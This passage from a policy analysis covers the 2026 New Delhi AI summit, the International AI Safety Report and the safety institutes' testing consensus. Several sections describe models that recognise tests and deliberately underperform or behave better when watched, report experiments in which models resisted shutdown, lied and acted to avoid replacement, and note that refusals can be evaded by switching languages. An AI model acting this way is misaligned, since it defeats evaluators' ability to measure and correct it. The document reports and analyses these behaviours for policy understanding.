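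India's role as host does not explain this by itself, since an earlier meeting there had agreed on language about risk. In July 2024, ministers of the Global Partnership on AI met in the same city and adopted a different text, also called the New Delhi Declaration. In it, they acknowledged emerging risks, "particularly advanced AI systems", and listed safety, security and potential malicious uses (GPAI, 2024). The 2026 summit needed agreement from many more governments, and the American position had changed by then.

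### What the word counts show

Word counts give a rougher comparison, but anyone can repeat them. The counts below cover the body of each text and exclude titles, headings, footnotes and lists of countries. Plurals and compounds such as "risks" and "risk-based" count as "risk". "Safety" counts even in names such as "AI Safety Summit", but "safe" does not.

| Text | Length in words (approx.) | "safety" | "risk" | "catastrophic" |
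|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 1,135 | 12 | 18 | 1 |
| Seoul, leaders, 2024 | 680 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Paris, 2025 | 800 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 890 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The New Delhi text is longer than the Seoul and Paris texts, so length does not explain the zeros. Use of the word "risk" also fell too steadily to be an accident of phrasing.

Word counts can mislead here. The Seoul leaders' declaration uses "safety" about 12 times per thousand words, slightly more than Bletchley's 11, yet it names no catastrophic danger. Several of its eight uses are in the names of meetings and documents. In the Seoul ministers' statement, a search for "safety" also finds "social safety nets", which are unrelated to frontier AI. The same statement describes biological weapons and AI systems escaping human control at some length without using the word "catastrophic", so a count of that word would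 miss the most detailed treatment of catastrophic risk in the summit series.

A count of zero can also mislead, because drafters may cover a subject in other words. The New Delhi declaration does not contain "harm", "misuse", "weapon", "cyber", "control" or "oversight" either. Of the possible substitutes, only "security" appears, in the passage already discussed. Word counts cannot show why the other words are missing, or whether any government tried to include them.

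### How wide support and weak wording go together

A summit declaration of this kind is not binding, and any government can decline to endorse it with few consequences. The host therefore has a reason to remove anything a government might object to, until only language acceptable to all of them remains. A sentence about loss of control could put off the United States, which regarded such talk as speculative, or a developing country that suspected it was a pretext for restricting its access to technology. Leaving the sentence out probably wouldn't make any government refuse to sign, because those that care about the subject rarely refuse over an omission.

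The organisers clearly wanted a long list of signatories. Vaishnaw expected at least 70, according to TIME, and the Indian government delayed the declaration from Friday to Saturday to collect more, Free Malaysia Today reported. The extra day added names but did not change the security passage, which had stayed the same since 10 February. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported 88 countries and organisations on the day of publication, and the ministry's list had reached 92 by the end of May 2026.

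Vague wording also let governments sign for opposite reasons. The declaration does not contain the word "governance", so both the EU and the United States could endorse it. The European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026) presented the EU's endorsement as a way of "strengthening global AI governance". On the day it came out, Kratsios told the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI.

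However, a declaration with many signatories need not be weakly worded. The Bletchley Declaration contains the word "catastrophic", and its supporters included the United States, China, India, Indonesia, Kenya and Saudi Arabia. Only 28 countries and the EU supported it, far fewer than in New Delhi, but they included the governments likely to have the most trouble agreeing. By 2026 the number of signatories had grown, but the hosts in Paris and New Delhi had also chosen different subjects, and Donald Trump's administration had replaced Joe Biden's. Four summits are too few to separate the effects of these changes.

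The weakness of the New Delhi passage is that it promises nothing specific enough to check later, not that it is voluntary. Safety measures at these summits had been voluntary since Seoul, and the Bletchley Declaration bound nobody either, though MeriTalk, an American publication on government technology, took the US signature as a sign of "a global shift toward voluntary safety measures". A voluntary promise can still be specific. For example, a group of governments could declare that they intend to test whether new frontier models can help with biological weapons and to share the results. The promise would be unenforceable, but journalists could ask a year later whether any of them had done it.

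### What the American signature says about the text

The 2025 Paris statement did not mention catastrophic risk, but the United States still refused to endorse it, as did Britain (Business Standard, 2025). Both countries endorsed the New Delhi text. Leaving out loss of control and weapons was therefore not enough to gain their support in 2025, so either something else in the wording mattered or their position had softened by the time of the New Delhi summit.

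AFP recalled that Washington had warned in Paris that regulation could slow innovation. The Trump administration would have disliked several passages in the Paris statement for that or other reasons. In them, governments wrote of coordinating international AI governance, avoiding market concentration, protecting human rights and gender equality, and making AI sustainable. They also reaffirmed their commitment to a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI governance at the UN. The New Delhi Declaration includes none of this, apart from a softer line on energy efficiency.

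The declaration's omission of the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue drew particular criticism. In *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026), DFRLab, the Atlantic Council's digital research group, called the omission striking because the UN had designed both as its central venues for AI governance. It warned that parallel initiatives could develop in isolation. The panel matters more than the dialogue for catastrophic risk because it could tell governments without their own AI safety institute how serious the danger is. Kratsios attacked the Global Dialogue in his speech, but it is unclear whether American negotiators had both references removed. The February drafts already lacked them and do not show who asked for their removal.

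Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation critical of the large AI companies, told AFP that the declaration was "another round of generic voluntary promises". She took its wide support, especially from a country that had declined to sign in Paris, as evidence that the agenda was "AI-industry approved" and did not meaningfully protect the public.

She is right that the declaration places no burden on the industry. It makes no request of any company and mentions industry only to recognise the importance of industry-led measures. The US signature is weaker evidence than she suggests. China and the EU also endorsed the text, and both regulate AI companies at home. Washington refused to sign the Paris statement, even though it too was non-binding and would have placed very little burden on American companies, so US approval does not depend only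 on what suits the industry. AFP also quoted Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns on AI safety, who was a little kinder and called the commitments "not completely inconsequential".

Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) gives a more hopeful interpretation. The Trump administration had criticised multilateral organisations and left several, so its signature on any joint text was notable. Brookings suggests that Washington, though opposed to binding rules and new international bodies, might be willing to cooperate with other countries voluntarily. The paper cites as evidence the part of Kratsios's speech that favoured some regulation.

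The two views are compatible, because Kak was judging what the declaration does for the public and Brookings was judging what the signature reveals about Washington. Brookings hedged its point, and it is the weaker of the two, because a government concedes little by endorsing a text that requires nothing of it. On the Friday of the summit, the United States also signed a bilateral declaration with India, in which the two governments pledged an approach to AI that is "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation". That declaration is probably a better guide to what the administration wanted, because it had to satisfy only two parties rather than 92.

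If the administration is open to cooperation on catastrophic risk, it could show this by signing a voluntary text that names such a risk. Under Biden, the United States signed two such texts, the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul ministers' statement.

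## What did the 2026 International AI Safety Report find, and how was it presented in New Delhi?

Governments requested the International AI Safety Report at Bletchley Park. The 2026 edition, the second in the series, came out on 3 February, thirteen days before the summit opened. It discusses at length the dangers that governments left out of the New Delhi Declaration.

### Who wrote it, and which governments backed it

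Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the series. The press release in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* credits over 100 independent experts as authors. That many people did contribute, but Bengio and colleagues put the writing team at over 30, and the others advised or reviewed. The British government commissioned the work, according to IISD, a research institute for sustainable development. The UK's AI Security Institute supplied nine of the secretariat's fourteen members.

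Outside specialists read the early drafts. A fuller draft then went to an advisory panel nominated by governments, to a group of senior researchers, and to reviewers from civil society and industry, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. The panel gave only technical feedback, and the writers decided which comments to accept. Governments therefore have less power over this report than over the UN's climate reports, whose summaries they approve line by line.

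The Report sets out evidence but is not allowed to recommend particular policies, leaving those choices to governments. It is written for officials who face what it calls an "evidence dilemma", because AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their dangers arrives slowly. Acting early may entrench a measure that doesn't work, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed. In practice, evidence is hard to separate from advice. For example, Bengio and colleagues found that several safeguards together protect better than one, and IISD presented this as a recommendation.

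Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated one member of the Report's advisory panel, according to Bengio and colleagues' summary.

| Region | Countries that nominated a panel member |
|---|---|
| Africa | Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda |
| Americas | Brazil, Canada, Chile, Mexico |
| Asia and the Pacific | Australia, China, India, Indonesia, Japan, New Zealand, Philippines, Singapore, South Korea |
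| Europe | France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland, Ukraine, United Kingdom |
| Middle East | Israel, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates |

Bengio confirmed before the summit that the United States had commented on earlier versions of the 2026 report but declined to back the final one, although the 2025 edition had listed the US Department of Commerce. The reason is unclear. Washington may have objected to the content, or it may have been avoiding international commitments in general, since in January it had also left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement.

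The United States did not back the Report, but this probably did little harm to the science. Researchers at Stanford, Harvard, Princeton and MIT helped write it, and the largest American developers reviewed it. The political loss is greater, because most of the leading developers are American companies. Within three weeks of declining to back the Report, the United States endorsed a declaration on AI that names none of the technology's risks.

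India nominated a panel member. Ashwini Vaishnaw's foreword is more specific about frontier safety than anything he said at the summit's opening. He called the world's risk management frameworks "still immature". He also highlighted thresholds for dangerous capabilities and "if-then" commitments, in which a company promises what it will do if a model crosses such a threshold. Neither idea appears in the declaration his government published less than three weeks later.

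### What it found about cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control

Bengio and colleagues consider the evidence robust for AI's role in cybersecurity, where they can point to real events, and less direct for dangers that depend on future systems, such as loss of control.

The International AI Safety Report found that AI systems can discover weaknesses in software and write malicious code. In one competition, an AI agent identified 77 percent of the vulnerabilities in real software. Criminal groups and state-linked attackers were already using general-purpose AI in their operations. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview published on the day of the Report's release, Bengio pointed to cyberattacks in late 2025 in which a group, allegedly sponsored by the Chinese state, used Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code. He said that the ability of language models to help hackers had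 grown far faster than the ability to detect and block such use.

The 77 percent figure covers only finding vulnerabilities, which is one step in an attack, and the software's owner can use the same agent to find and fix them. Bengio and colleagues therefore left open whether attackers or defenders would gain more. Since then, agents have gone further than any case they described. METR, an American organisation that measures what AI agents can do, reported in its *Brief independent investigation* (August 2026) that in July, during a test of their hacking skills, about 700 OpenAI agents had joined a real attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

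The evidence on biological and chemical weapons mostly concerns knowledge. General-purpose systems could supply details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions. They also matched or beat human experts on some relevant written tests, such as working out why a virology procedure had failed. The report says it is difficult to judge how far practical obstacles still hold people back.

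The extra safeguards that several developers added in 2025 don't show that novices can now build weapons. Being unable to rule out meaningful help to novices is a sensible reason for caution, but it reflects the limits of testing as much as the models' abilities. Four months after the report, Anthropic made a stronger claim in *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Such actors already have laboratories and trained staff, so the uncertainty about novices remains.

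Bengio and colleagues found that the AI systems of late 2025 were not yet capable of causing a loss of control. But the systems were improving in relevant areas, including the ability to work alone, and this trend worried the writers more than the current level of ability. AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Half an hour is still short for an agent that would have to copy itself and stay hidden to escape control.

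The Report treats future AI progress as uncertain and includes four OECD scenarios for 2030, which range from stagnation to faster improvement. Progress could slow if developers run short of data or energy, or speed up if AI systems begin to accelerate AI research. If the pace of 2025 continued, experts expected that by 2030 AI would complete well-defined software tasks that take engineers several days.

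The half-hour figure was soon out of date. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The two numbers are not directly comparable, since METR's measure requires success only half the time, but the increase is large even after generously allowing for that difference.

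### Why it matters that models can recognise a test

All of these judgements depend partly on tests, and Bengio and colleagues found that the tests had become less reliable. Before releasing a model, the developer or an AI safety institute gives it tasks that resemble dangerous ones to estimate what it can do and how it tends to behave. This works only if the model behaves much the same after release. During 2025, models more often distinguished tests from real use and found loopholes in the tests.

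Bengio said before the summit that some models performed worse in tests than they could, and others behaved better than they otherwise would. Researchers had studied the intermediate steps that models write out before they answer, and concluded that the difference between their behaviour in tests and elsewhere was not a coincidence.

A model that recognises a test can hide an ability by deliberately performing badly. For example, a laboratory might ask it to correct a faulty procedure for growing a virus, receive a deliberately poor answer, and record that the model would be of little use to a terrorist. A model can also hide a tendency by behaving better during tests than it otherwise would. If it accepts an order to shut down during such a test, the testers can't tell from this whether it would accept the same order in the middle of a real job.

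Suppose, hypothetically, that one new model in five is dangerous, and that a test catches nine out of ten dangerous models and never flags a safe one. A model that passes then has about a 2 percent chance of being dangerous. If half of the dangerous models recognise the test and behave well during it, the test catches only 45 percent of dangerous models. The chance that a passing model is dangerous rises to about 12 percent, but a tester who doesn't know that some models recognise the test will still report 2 percent.

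A good result is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it used to be, though a bad result is still strong evidence of danger. This is a particular problem for if-then commitments, in which a company promises extra safeguards once a test shows a dangerous ability. If the model hides that ability, the promise never takes effect. Twelve companies published or updated plans for managing such risks in 2025, and most of these plans are voluntary.

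A sceptic could reply that a model can recognise a test without planning to deceive anyone. Models learn from huge amounts of text, including exams, and may simply respond differently to anything that looks like one. That may well explain some of the cases. Knowing the cause hardly helps a tester who needs a reliable answer today, but it affects what to do next. If the cause is a habit, testers could solve much of the problem by making their tests look like ordinary work, but a model that conceals things in pursuit of a goal would look for other signs that it was being tested.

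Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between how AI systems perform in tests before release and how they perform in real use. Standard tests often overstate how useful a system is because they leave out much of the difficulty of real tasks. They propose combining several layers of protection, including tests before release, incident reports afterwards, and defences outside the model, such as controls on the materials for a biological weapon. Monitoring after release is hardest for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Developers cannot recall these models if a test missed something.

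### The session on the Report

The summit session on the Report took place on Friday 20 February, from 10 to 11 am, the day after the formal opening and the leaders' plenary. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026) contains a transcript. Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026) described Bengio as launching the Report at the session, although it had already been public for seventeen days.

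Despite the title, the only minister who spoke was Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development. Bengio gave an overview and then joined a panel with Teo, Alondra Nelson, a former deputy director of the White House science office, and Adam Beaumont, director of the UK's AI Security Institute. Lee Tiedrich of the University of Maryland moderated. All the speakers except Teo had worked on the Report or managed people who did. Nelson and Tiedrich had been senior advisers to it, and Beaumont's institute had provided most of its secretariat.

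The speakers included no serving American or Chinese official and no Indian official, although an Indian minister had written one of the forewords. On the same day, Michael Kratsios told the summit that policy should not focus on speculative risks. The panel would have been well placed to answer him, but he and the panelists never appeared on stage together.

When Tiedrich asked what had changed most between 2025 and 2026, Bengio chose the growing autonomy of AI systems. A chatbot user reads its answer and decides what to do with it, while an agent may work for hours or days with passwords and internet access. "Having AIs that are more autonomous means less oversight," he said. He wanted the technology to be much more reliable before companies deployed agents this way. He also worried about what happens when agents begin to interact with each other, which researchers had not yet studied enough.

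He then argued against waiting for "an AGI moment", a single point at which AI reaches human level in every ability (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). The abilities of current systems are so uneven that a system could be dangerous in one field while remaining incompetent in another. He wanted scientists to assess each ability separately, and to assess systems' goals as well. Researchers were seeing AI systems with goals that people would not want them to have, and systems that acted against their instructions and moral training.

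This was the most direct reference to loss of control in the discussion, and Bengio introduced it as something he hadn't "mentioned too much" in his presentation. His emphasis on agents is understandable, because the audience was mixed and agents with passwords were already a practical concern for businesses. But people who came to learn what the Report contained about loss of control would have heard more about agents than about loss of control itself.

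Press accounts of the hour-long event differed widely. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight* led with agents that act alone and governments that may not be ready for them. Rediff led with Bengio's view of AGI, and also covered fabricated intimate images, weak guardrails and his complaint that governments were doing too little about job losses. It quoted the Report on cyberattacks, including the competition result, but did not mention biological weapons or loss of control.

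### How the panel replied

Teo argued that countries that import AI have a practical interest in its safety. Singapore builds no aircraft, she said, but it could not run a major airport without caring how others build and maintain them. She wanted governments to turn research into standards and laws, but carefully, so that they did not falsely promise citizens protection. She later contrasted AI with IKEA furniture, which the company tests so that parents don't have to. Buyers of AI have no such assurance, and she mentioned insurance schemes as a possible way to give developers the right incentives.

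Her examples of danger were more familiar than the Report's most severe ones. She described a new Singaporean law that requires online services to remove harmful AI-generated images once someone notifies them. She also warned about cyberattacks by and against AI systems, and thought the risks could easily get out of control where many agents work together.

When Tiedrich asked who should evaluate AI systems, Teo also explained what she could persuade other governments to discuss. She said she would begin with "near and present dangers" in Southeast Asia. Almost every policymaker she met was upset about harmful images made with AI. If the conversation felt too theoretical, she said, they would lose interest and countries would not even build the foundations for working together.

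Teo's advice is probably sound diplomacy, because ministers who have learned to cooperate on fabricated images will at least know whom to call about something worse. But cooperation may stop there, since the methods hardly overlap. A rule about removing images doesn't help test whether a model can assist with a pathogen. For anyone concerned with catastrophic risk, cybersecurity, which Teo named as her second priority, is a better place to start because the same tests can cover ordinary crime and attacks on a national scale.

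Tiedrich asked Nelson whether the Report had been right to look beyond catastrophic risks, and Nelson said this breadth was why she had stayed involved. She was most concerned that harms such as manipulation, anxiety about jobs and people's loss of control over their own decisions could build on each other and together damage democracy. She thought a medical system's wrong diagnosis was in some ways as important as a biological risk. Bengio agreed that these wider harms mattered and added that they could also become catastrophic, though more slowly, because so many people use the systems.

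Nelson hoped the Report would give policymakers "stronger political spines". She also thought governments could fund research on AI's risks before deployment, much as the Human Genome Project set aside 3 percent of its research budget in the early 1990s to study the possible harms of its own work. When someone illegally edited human embryos years later, scientists had already discussed why this was wrong. A comparable share of what companies now spend on AI would be an enormous sum, though a public research project can set aside part of its own budget more easily than governments can direct private investment.

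Beaumont, who has a background in national security, addressed severe misuse more directly than the others. He singled out cybersecurity and biology, and said that models' cyber abilities had developed rapidly even in the previous few weeks. Models could help at many stages of an attack, he said, but he was "not yet seeing that fully autonomous". His institute was studying what would happen when these abilities were combined with greater autonomy. The attack on Hugging Face five months later showed some of what could happen.

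He also described how testing has to adapt. A model may do better with more computing power, so a test that allows too little will underestimate its abilities. His institute had started running cyber tests on simulated networks, which resemble a real attack more closely than isolated puzzles do. He hoped that independent evaluators would become much more common, and mentioned Inspect, a free testing tool that his institute developed and that companies and governments already use. Better tests would measure abilities more accurately, but they don't solve the problem of models that can detect when they are being tested, and the panel did not return to it.

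### Bengio's talk at the research symposium

Two days before the session on the Report, Bengio spoke at a separate research symposium inside the summit venue. The government organised the symposium through the IndiaAI Mission, whose *Research Symposium on AI and its Impact (RSAI 2026)* describes it as a one-day meeting to turn AI research into practical results. DQIndia's *India to champion edge AI solutions with real-world impact* (2026) dates it to 18 February, the third day of the summit.

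Bengio seems to have been blunter there about loss of control than he was on the Friday. Aktagon's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) is an unsigned summary of the day, not a transcript, so its details need some caution. According to this summary, he told the researchers that advanced systems in controlled experiments had tried to resist shutdown, lied to reach their goals, behaved differently when they knew they were being tested, and crossed ethical boundaries to avoid replacement. He also argued that telling AI systems to be helpful and harmless was not enough.

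He then proposed an alternative from his own research, which is not part of the Report. He calls it Scientist AI, and it would understand and predict the world without having goals or intentions. Today's language models learn by imitating human writing, which includes lies and hidden agendas. Scientist AI would learn to explain why people write what they do, and so build a consistent picture of the reality behind the text. Its predictions would not depend on their consequences, just as the laws of physics don't change to suit anyone. People would decide how to use its answers.

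The idea addresses the tendency to undermine human control, one of the Report's three conditions for loss of control, since a system without goals has no reason to resist its operators. It would do less to prevent severe misuse, because an accurate prediction about a pathogen is just as useful to a terrorist. It also has a commercial problem, because companies are selling agents to customers who want software that gets things done. And someone could build an agent around a good predictor.

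The other speakers at the symposium held a wider range of views than the Friday panel, so Bengio's concerns appeared in the official programme as one scientist's research agenda among several. According to Aktagon, Vaishnaw stressed practical uses in health, farming and climate, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind described AI as a tool for scientific discovery. Wendy Hall, a British computer scientist, called for systematic measurement of AI systems and cooperation on safety standards. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and has long dismissed warnings that AI could wipe out humanity, argued that researchers should abandon today's language models for systems that learn how the physical world works.

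He also gave an update on technical problems at AI Safety Connect, a side event for more than 250 people from government, industry and universities, according to Newswav's *"GenAI risks overtake safety systems," says tech experts*. The event's main day was also Wednesday 18 February, but Globethics' *Policy dialogue panel* lists it at the Imperial Hotel, away from the summit venue.

### What Bengio expected, and what happened

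Before the summit began, Bengio told Transformer that he did not expect "actual international treaties". But he thought countries could coordinate informally, and that events such as the one in India helped them do so. Speaking as a researcher and not as chair of the Report, he said an international agreement was in countries' own interest, because each wants the others to follow rules. He gave the management of nuclear risks as a precedent.

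He was right about treaties, and the New Delhi Declaration does not cite the Report either. Timing does little to explain the omission, because although the security passage was already in its final form a week after the Report's publication, a reference would have taken only one sentence. India, Britain, China and 26 other countries had nominated advisers to the Report, so most of the work of agreeing on a neutral mention was already done. The most likely obstacle was the United States, which had refused to back the Report, though no public record shows that anyone proposed mentioning it.

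The informal coordination he hoped for is much harder to check, because officials don't publish minutes of informal conversations. Some may have happened among the AI safety institutes, which agreed on principles for evaluating models. Teo's account of what her colleagues would listen to is some evidence that such coordination was possible, but also that it might be narrow at first.

Bengio thought that the Report lacked a link to political decisions. On the panel, he suggested an extra step in which scientists, including economists and social scientists, would set out several reasonable policies and the likely consequences of each, and of doing nothing, without saying which to choose. This could help ministers who accept the evidence but don't know what to do with it. It would help less with a government that doesn't accept it, and deciding which policies are reasonable would quickly become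 political.

Near the end of the session, an audience member asked how the growing interest in national sovereignty affected AI safety. Bengio answered that sovereignty did not mean building walls, because many of the risks cross borders, and that countries would eventually need international agreements and the technology to verify them. "We are far from that," he said. Teo agreed that sovereignty did not mean building walls.

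## What did the network of AI safety institutes do in New Delhi?

The AI safety institutes planned to meet at the summit, but none of them seems to have published an account of the meeting. On 13 February 2026, three days before the summit opened, their joint body, the Network, published a short list of points the institutes agreed on about testing AI, followed by five questions they had not settled. Governments rely on such tests to judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon or might escape human control.

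The Network's members are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. The idea came from the Seoul summit, where ten countries signed a statement of intent, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). The Network began work in November 2024. The European Commission announced at the time that members planned joint tests of AI models and a joint statement on assessing the risks of advanced AI. In July 2025 they published the results of a third joint test, this time of AI agents. Three members ran its cybersecurity strand, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

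### India and its own institute

India hosted the summit but did not belong to the Network. techUK's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026), a summit diary from a British technology trade association, mentions in passing that India had announced its own AI Safety Institute. The diary gives no budget, director or opening date, and an announcement doesn't show that an institute can test a model. India had still not joined the Network by July 2026, when it had the same ten members.

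Membership could matter because institutes can share results with each other that they would not publish, such as a new way to bypass a model's safeguards. An Indian ministry that wanted such a result would have to ask a member or the developer for it. India's own project, the Trusted AI Commons, is unsuitable for sharing such results because it is open to everyone.

### The new name

At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members renamed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The meeting took place alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. The UK government's press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, contains the word "safety" only in the Network's old name and does not contain "risk". Kanishka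 Narayan, the British AI minister, said the mission was "to make trust the foundation of progress". The release presents public trust as a condition for adopting AI, which would in turn bring jobs and growth.

The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names. The British institute did so on 14 February 2025, according to a note on UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later that year. Under its old name, the British institute had described its mission as giving governments an empirical understanding of the safety of frontier AI.

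A later American case suggests that the institutes may not have given up on catastrophic risk. A few months after the summit, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that houses CAISI, also removed "safety" from the name of its consortium of companies and universities. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* described this as part of a continuing shift under Donald Trump. But NIST announced at the same time that the consortium would restart its task group on chemical and biological security, so specialists can evidently keep studying weapons under a name that doesn't mention safety. The new name may still affect what they say in public, and a minister who reads only the press release would not learn that the institutes had ever worked on risk.

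### How Britain and the United States described the Network

On 13 February the British and American institutes each introduced the list on its own website. Both wrote that the Network strengthens the science behind AI evaluation, but they gave different reasons for wanting this.

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes the purpose of the Network's work as building trust and supporting "confident adoption". People develop and use AI across borders, so countries need shared ways to understand it. The paper presents the Network as providing a common good, with Britain coordinating the work.

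The American account emphasizes national advantage. CAISI takes part to further technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). CAISI promised to keep advocating for US interests in the Network's discussions, including those at the summit. It also pointed out that it had founded the Network, hosted the San Diego meeting, and published a draft guide that the members' preliminary consensus reflected in many respects.

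American values have no obvious bearing on measurement. Whether a model can correct a failed procedure for growing a virus doesn't depend on whether the test is run in Nairobi or Washington. Values matter more in deciding what to test, since one government may care most about political censorship in a model's answers and another about pathogens. The statement was probably also meant for readers in Washington. The administration distrusted international bodies, as Michael Kratsios made plain in a speech a week later, so an agency that wanted to stay in an international network had good reason to describe its work as serving the United States.

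The two institutes also described the scope differently. The British heading refers to AI evaluations in general, and the American one to automated evaluations, in which software scores the answers. The American wording matches the Network's first guide, which came out five months later and covered only automated evaluations.

### What the members agreed on

The Network's eight points of agreement are about how to run a test and report it.

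| Point of agreement | What evaluators should do |
|---|---|
| Clear objectives | Decide before testing what they want to find out |
| Transparency | Explain methods so that others can, in principle, repeat the test |
| Suitable conditions | Test the model at its best or in expected use, depending on the objective |
| Quality checks | Look for serious errors, for example by reading transcripts |
| Separate reporting | Describe each test individually, including how they drew out the model's abilities |
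| Clear headline findings | Make the main results understandable to policymakers |
| Validity | State the uncertainty and make tests resemble real use |
| Languages and cultures | Check whether models perform reliably in different settings |

Most of this is ordinary scientific practice, and governments seem unlikely to object to it. The last point best fits India's interest in multilingual AI, and it also bears on severe misuse. The members noted that safeguards may work differently depending on where and how people use a system. For example, a model might refuse a question about nerve agents in English but answer it in a language its developer hardly tested, so a user could get around the refusal by switching languages.

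One of the five open questions is how to test whole AI systems, meaning a model together with its tools and permissions. The members agreed that evaluators should test systems but not on the best way to do it. This question is more relevant to loss of control than the one about how flexible report templates should be, which has little to do with catastrophic risk.

They also left open what evaluators should prioritise when they are short of money, people or time. This is partly a legal question for the EU, because its AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. On 19 February, the leaders' day in New Delhi, the European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026) announced research by Commission staff on how such tests can be informative without becoming an excessive burden. The network left open two other questions, about theories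 of harm and secrecy, but agreed on testing a model at its best.

### Testing a model at its best

A model may fail to show an ability in a test because the question confuses it or because it refuses to answer. A refusal is evidence about the model's safeguards, not its knowledge. Evaluators therefore use elicitation, which means drawing out an ability the model already has. They may rewrite the instructions, let the model reason for longer, or run it with its safeguards off.

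Whether to measure a model's best or typical performance depends on who would use the ability, and an average score can greatly understate the danger of severe misuse. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in one of ten attempts. A company checking its own network would consider the model unreliable. But a criminal who can run it ten times has about a 65 percent chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

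Elicitation can also go wrong in the other direction. An evaluator who keeps changing the instructions until the score rises may end up with instructions that suit only those particular questions. In their July guide, NAAIMES's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science Best Practice* (2026), the members recommend splitting the questions into three separate sets. Evaluators explore with two to five questions, use 70 to 80 percent for tuning, and keep the remaining 20 to 30 percent for the final score. They should not look at the final set until they have finished tuning.

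This makes the result less biased but also less precise. With 100 questions, an evaluator might explore with 5, tune with 75 and have 20 left for the final test. If the model answers 10 of those 20 correctly, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 30 to 70 percent. A company that had promised extra safeguards at 60 percent could not tell from this result whether its model had reached that threshold. The members call their percentages a rule of thumb and note that a smaller share is enough for tuning when the collection of questions is large. Large collections are harder to get in fields such as virology, where specialists have to write the questions.

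Even 100 questions in the final set leave considerable uncertainty about a model's score. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry ministry (ISED), the Canadian institute gives the example of a model that scores 83 percent on such a test. The 95 percent interval is 74 to 89 percent, so a score of 87 would not show that another model was better.

### Does a test need a theory of harm?

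Some evaluators begin with a risk model, a theory of how the ability they measure could lead to real harm. For a biological weapon, the theory might be that novices are held back by a lack of practical laboratory advice, which an AI model could supply. The theory could be wrong, and even if it is right, the test questions may not reflect the mistakes novices make.

Officials need such a theory to work out what else they must know before a high score on a virology test should worry them. But a mistaken theory can lead testers to measure the wrong ability. This is a bigger problem for loss of control, because researchers have no past cases to check their theories against.

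Participants in San Diego objected that many evaluations, such as public benchmarks, don't measure risk. They were right that comparing how well two models translate doesn't require a theory of how they could cause mass harm. A compromise would be to require a risk model only from evaluators who claim to measure danger. The members did not state this compromise, but they had already agreed on something close to it. Under their point on transparency, anyone who uses results to support claims about real-world effects should explain the justification and the uncertainty.

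### What should stay secret?

The members also had not agreed on how much to publish. Openness lets others find mistakes in a test, but a full description of how testers drew out a dangerous ability also shows others how to do it.

Canada's answer, published after the summit, is to release as much as possible by default but withhold three kinds of material: test questions and answers on weapons or cyberattacks, successful ways around safeguards, and a large share of any questions that developers could train on. The Canadian institute suggests different levels of detail for the public, trusted bodies such as members of the Network, and the model's developer. The public would learn how the testers built and checked their questions, and perhaps see some invented examples, but not the real questions.

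This arrangement is reasonable, though it weakens outside checks. If a member reports that a model gives no useful help with weapons, an independent scientist cannot repeat the test and must trust the institute. Governments outside the Network are in a similar position unless a member or a developer shares more with them.

### Why the list names no danger

The February list does not include loss of control or weapons of any kind. The members came closest in their question about secrecy, where they mentioned "concerning capabilities" without saying what these were.

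A measurement body has good reasons to keep its advice general. The advice to separate tuning questions from final ones applies equally to a test on nerve agents and a test on tax law. General advice also reaches more people, such as a firm that tests hospital chatbots, and the institutes can give it without revealing what they know about weapons.

This does not fully explain the omission, because the Network had put risk assessment in its programme in 2024. One document can cover both methods and dangers. Canada's post names chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists loss of control among its systemic risks. Some members were therefore willing to name these dangers, but the ten left them out of what they published together. They needed the agreement of the United States, although no published record shows that it asked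 for any omission.

### The meeting at the summit

The British institute announced that the network's members would meet at the summit to compare lessons, try their approaches on real uses of AI, and agree on priorities for the next phase. CAISI also expected discussions there. Nothing more is publicly known about the agenda, and neither institute gave a date, a place or a list of participants.

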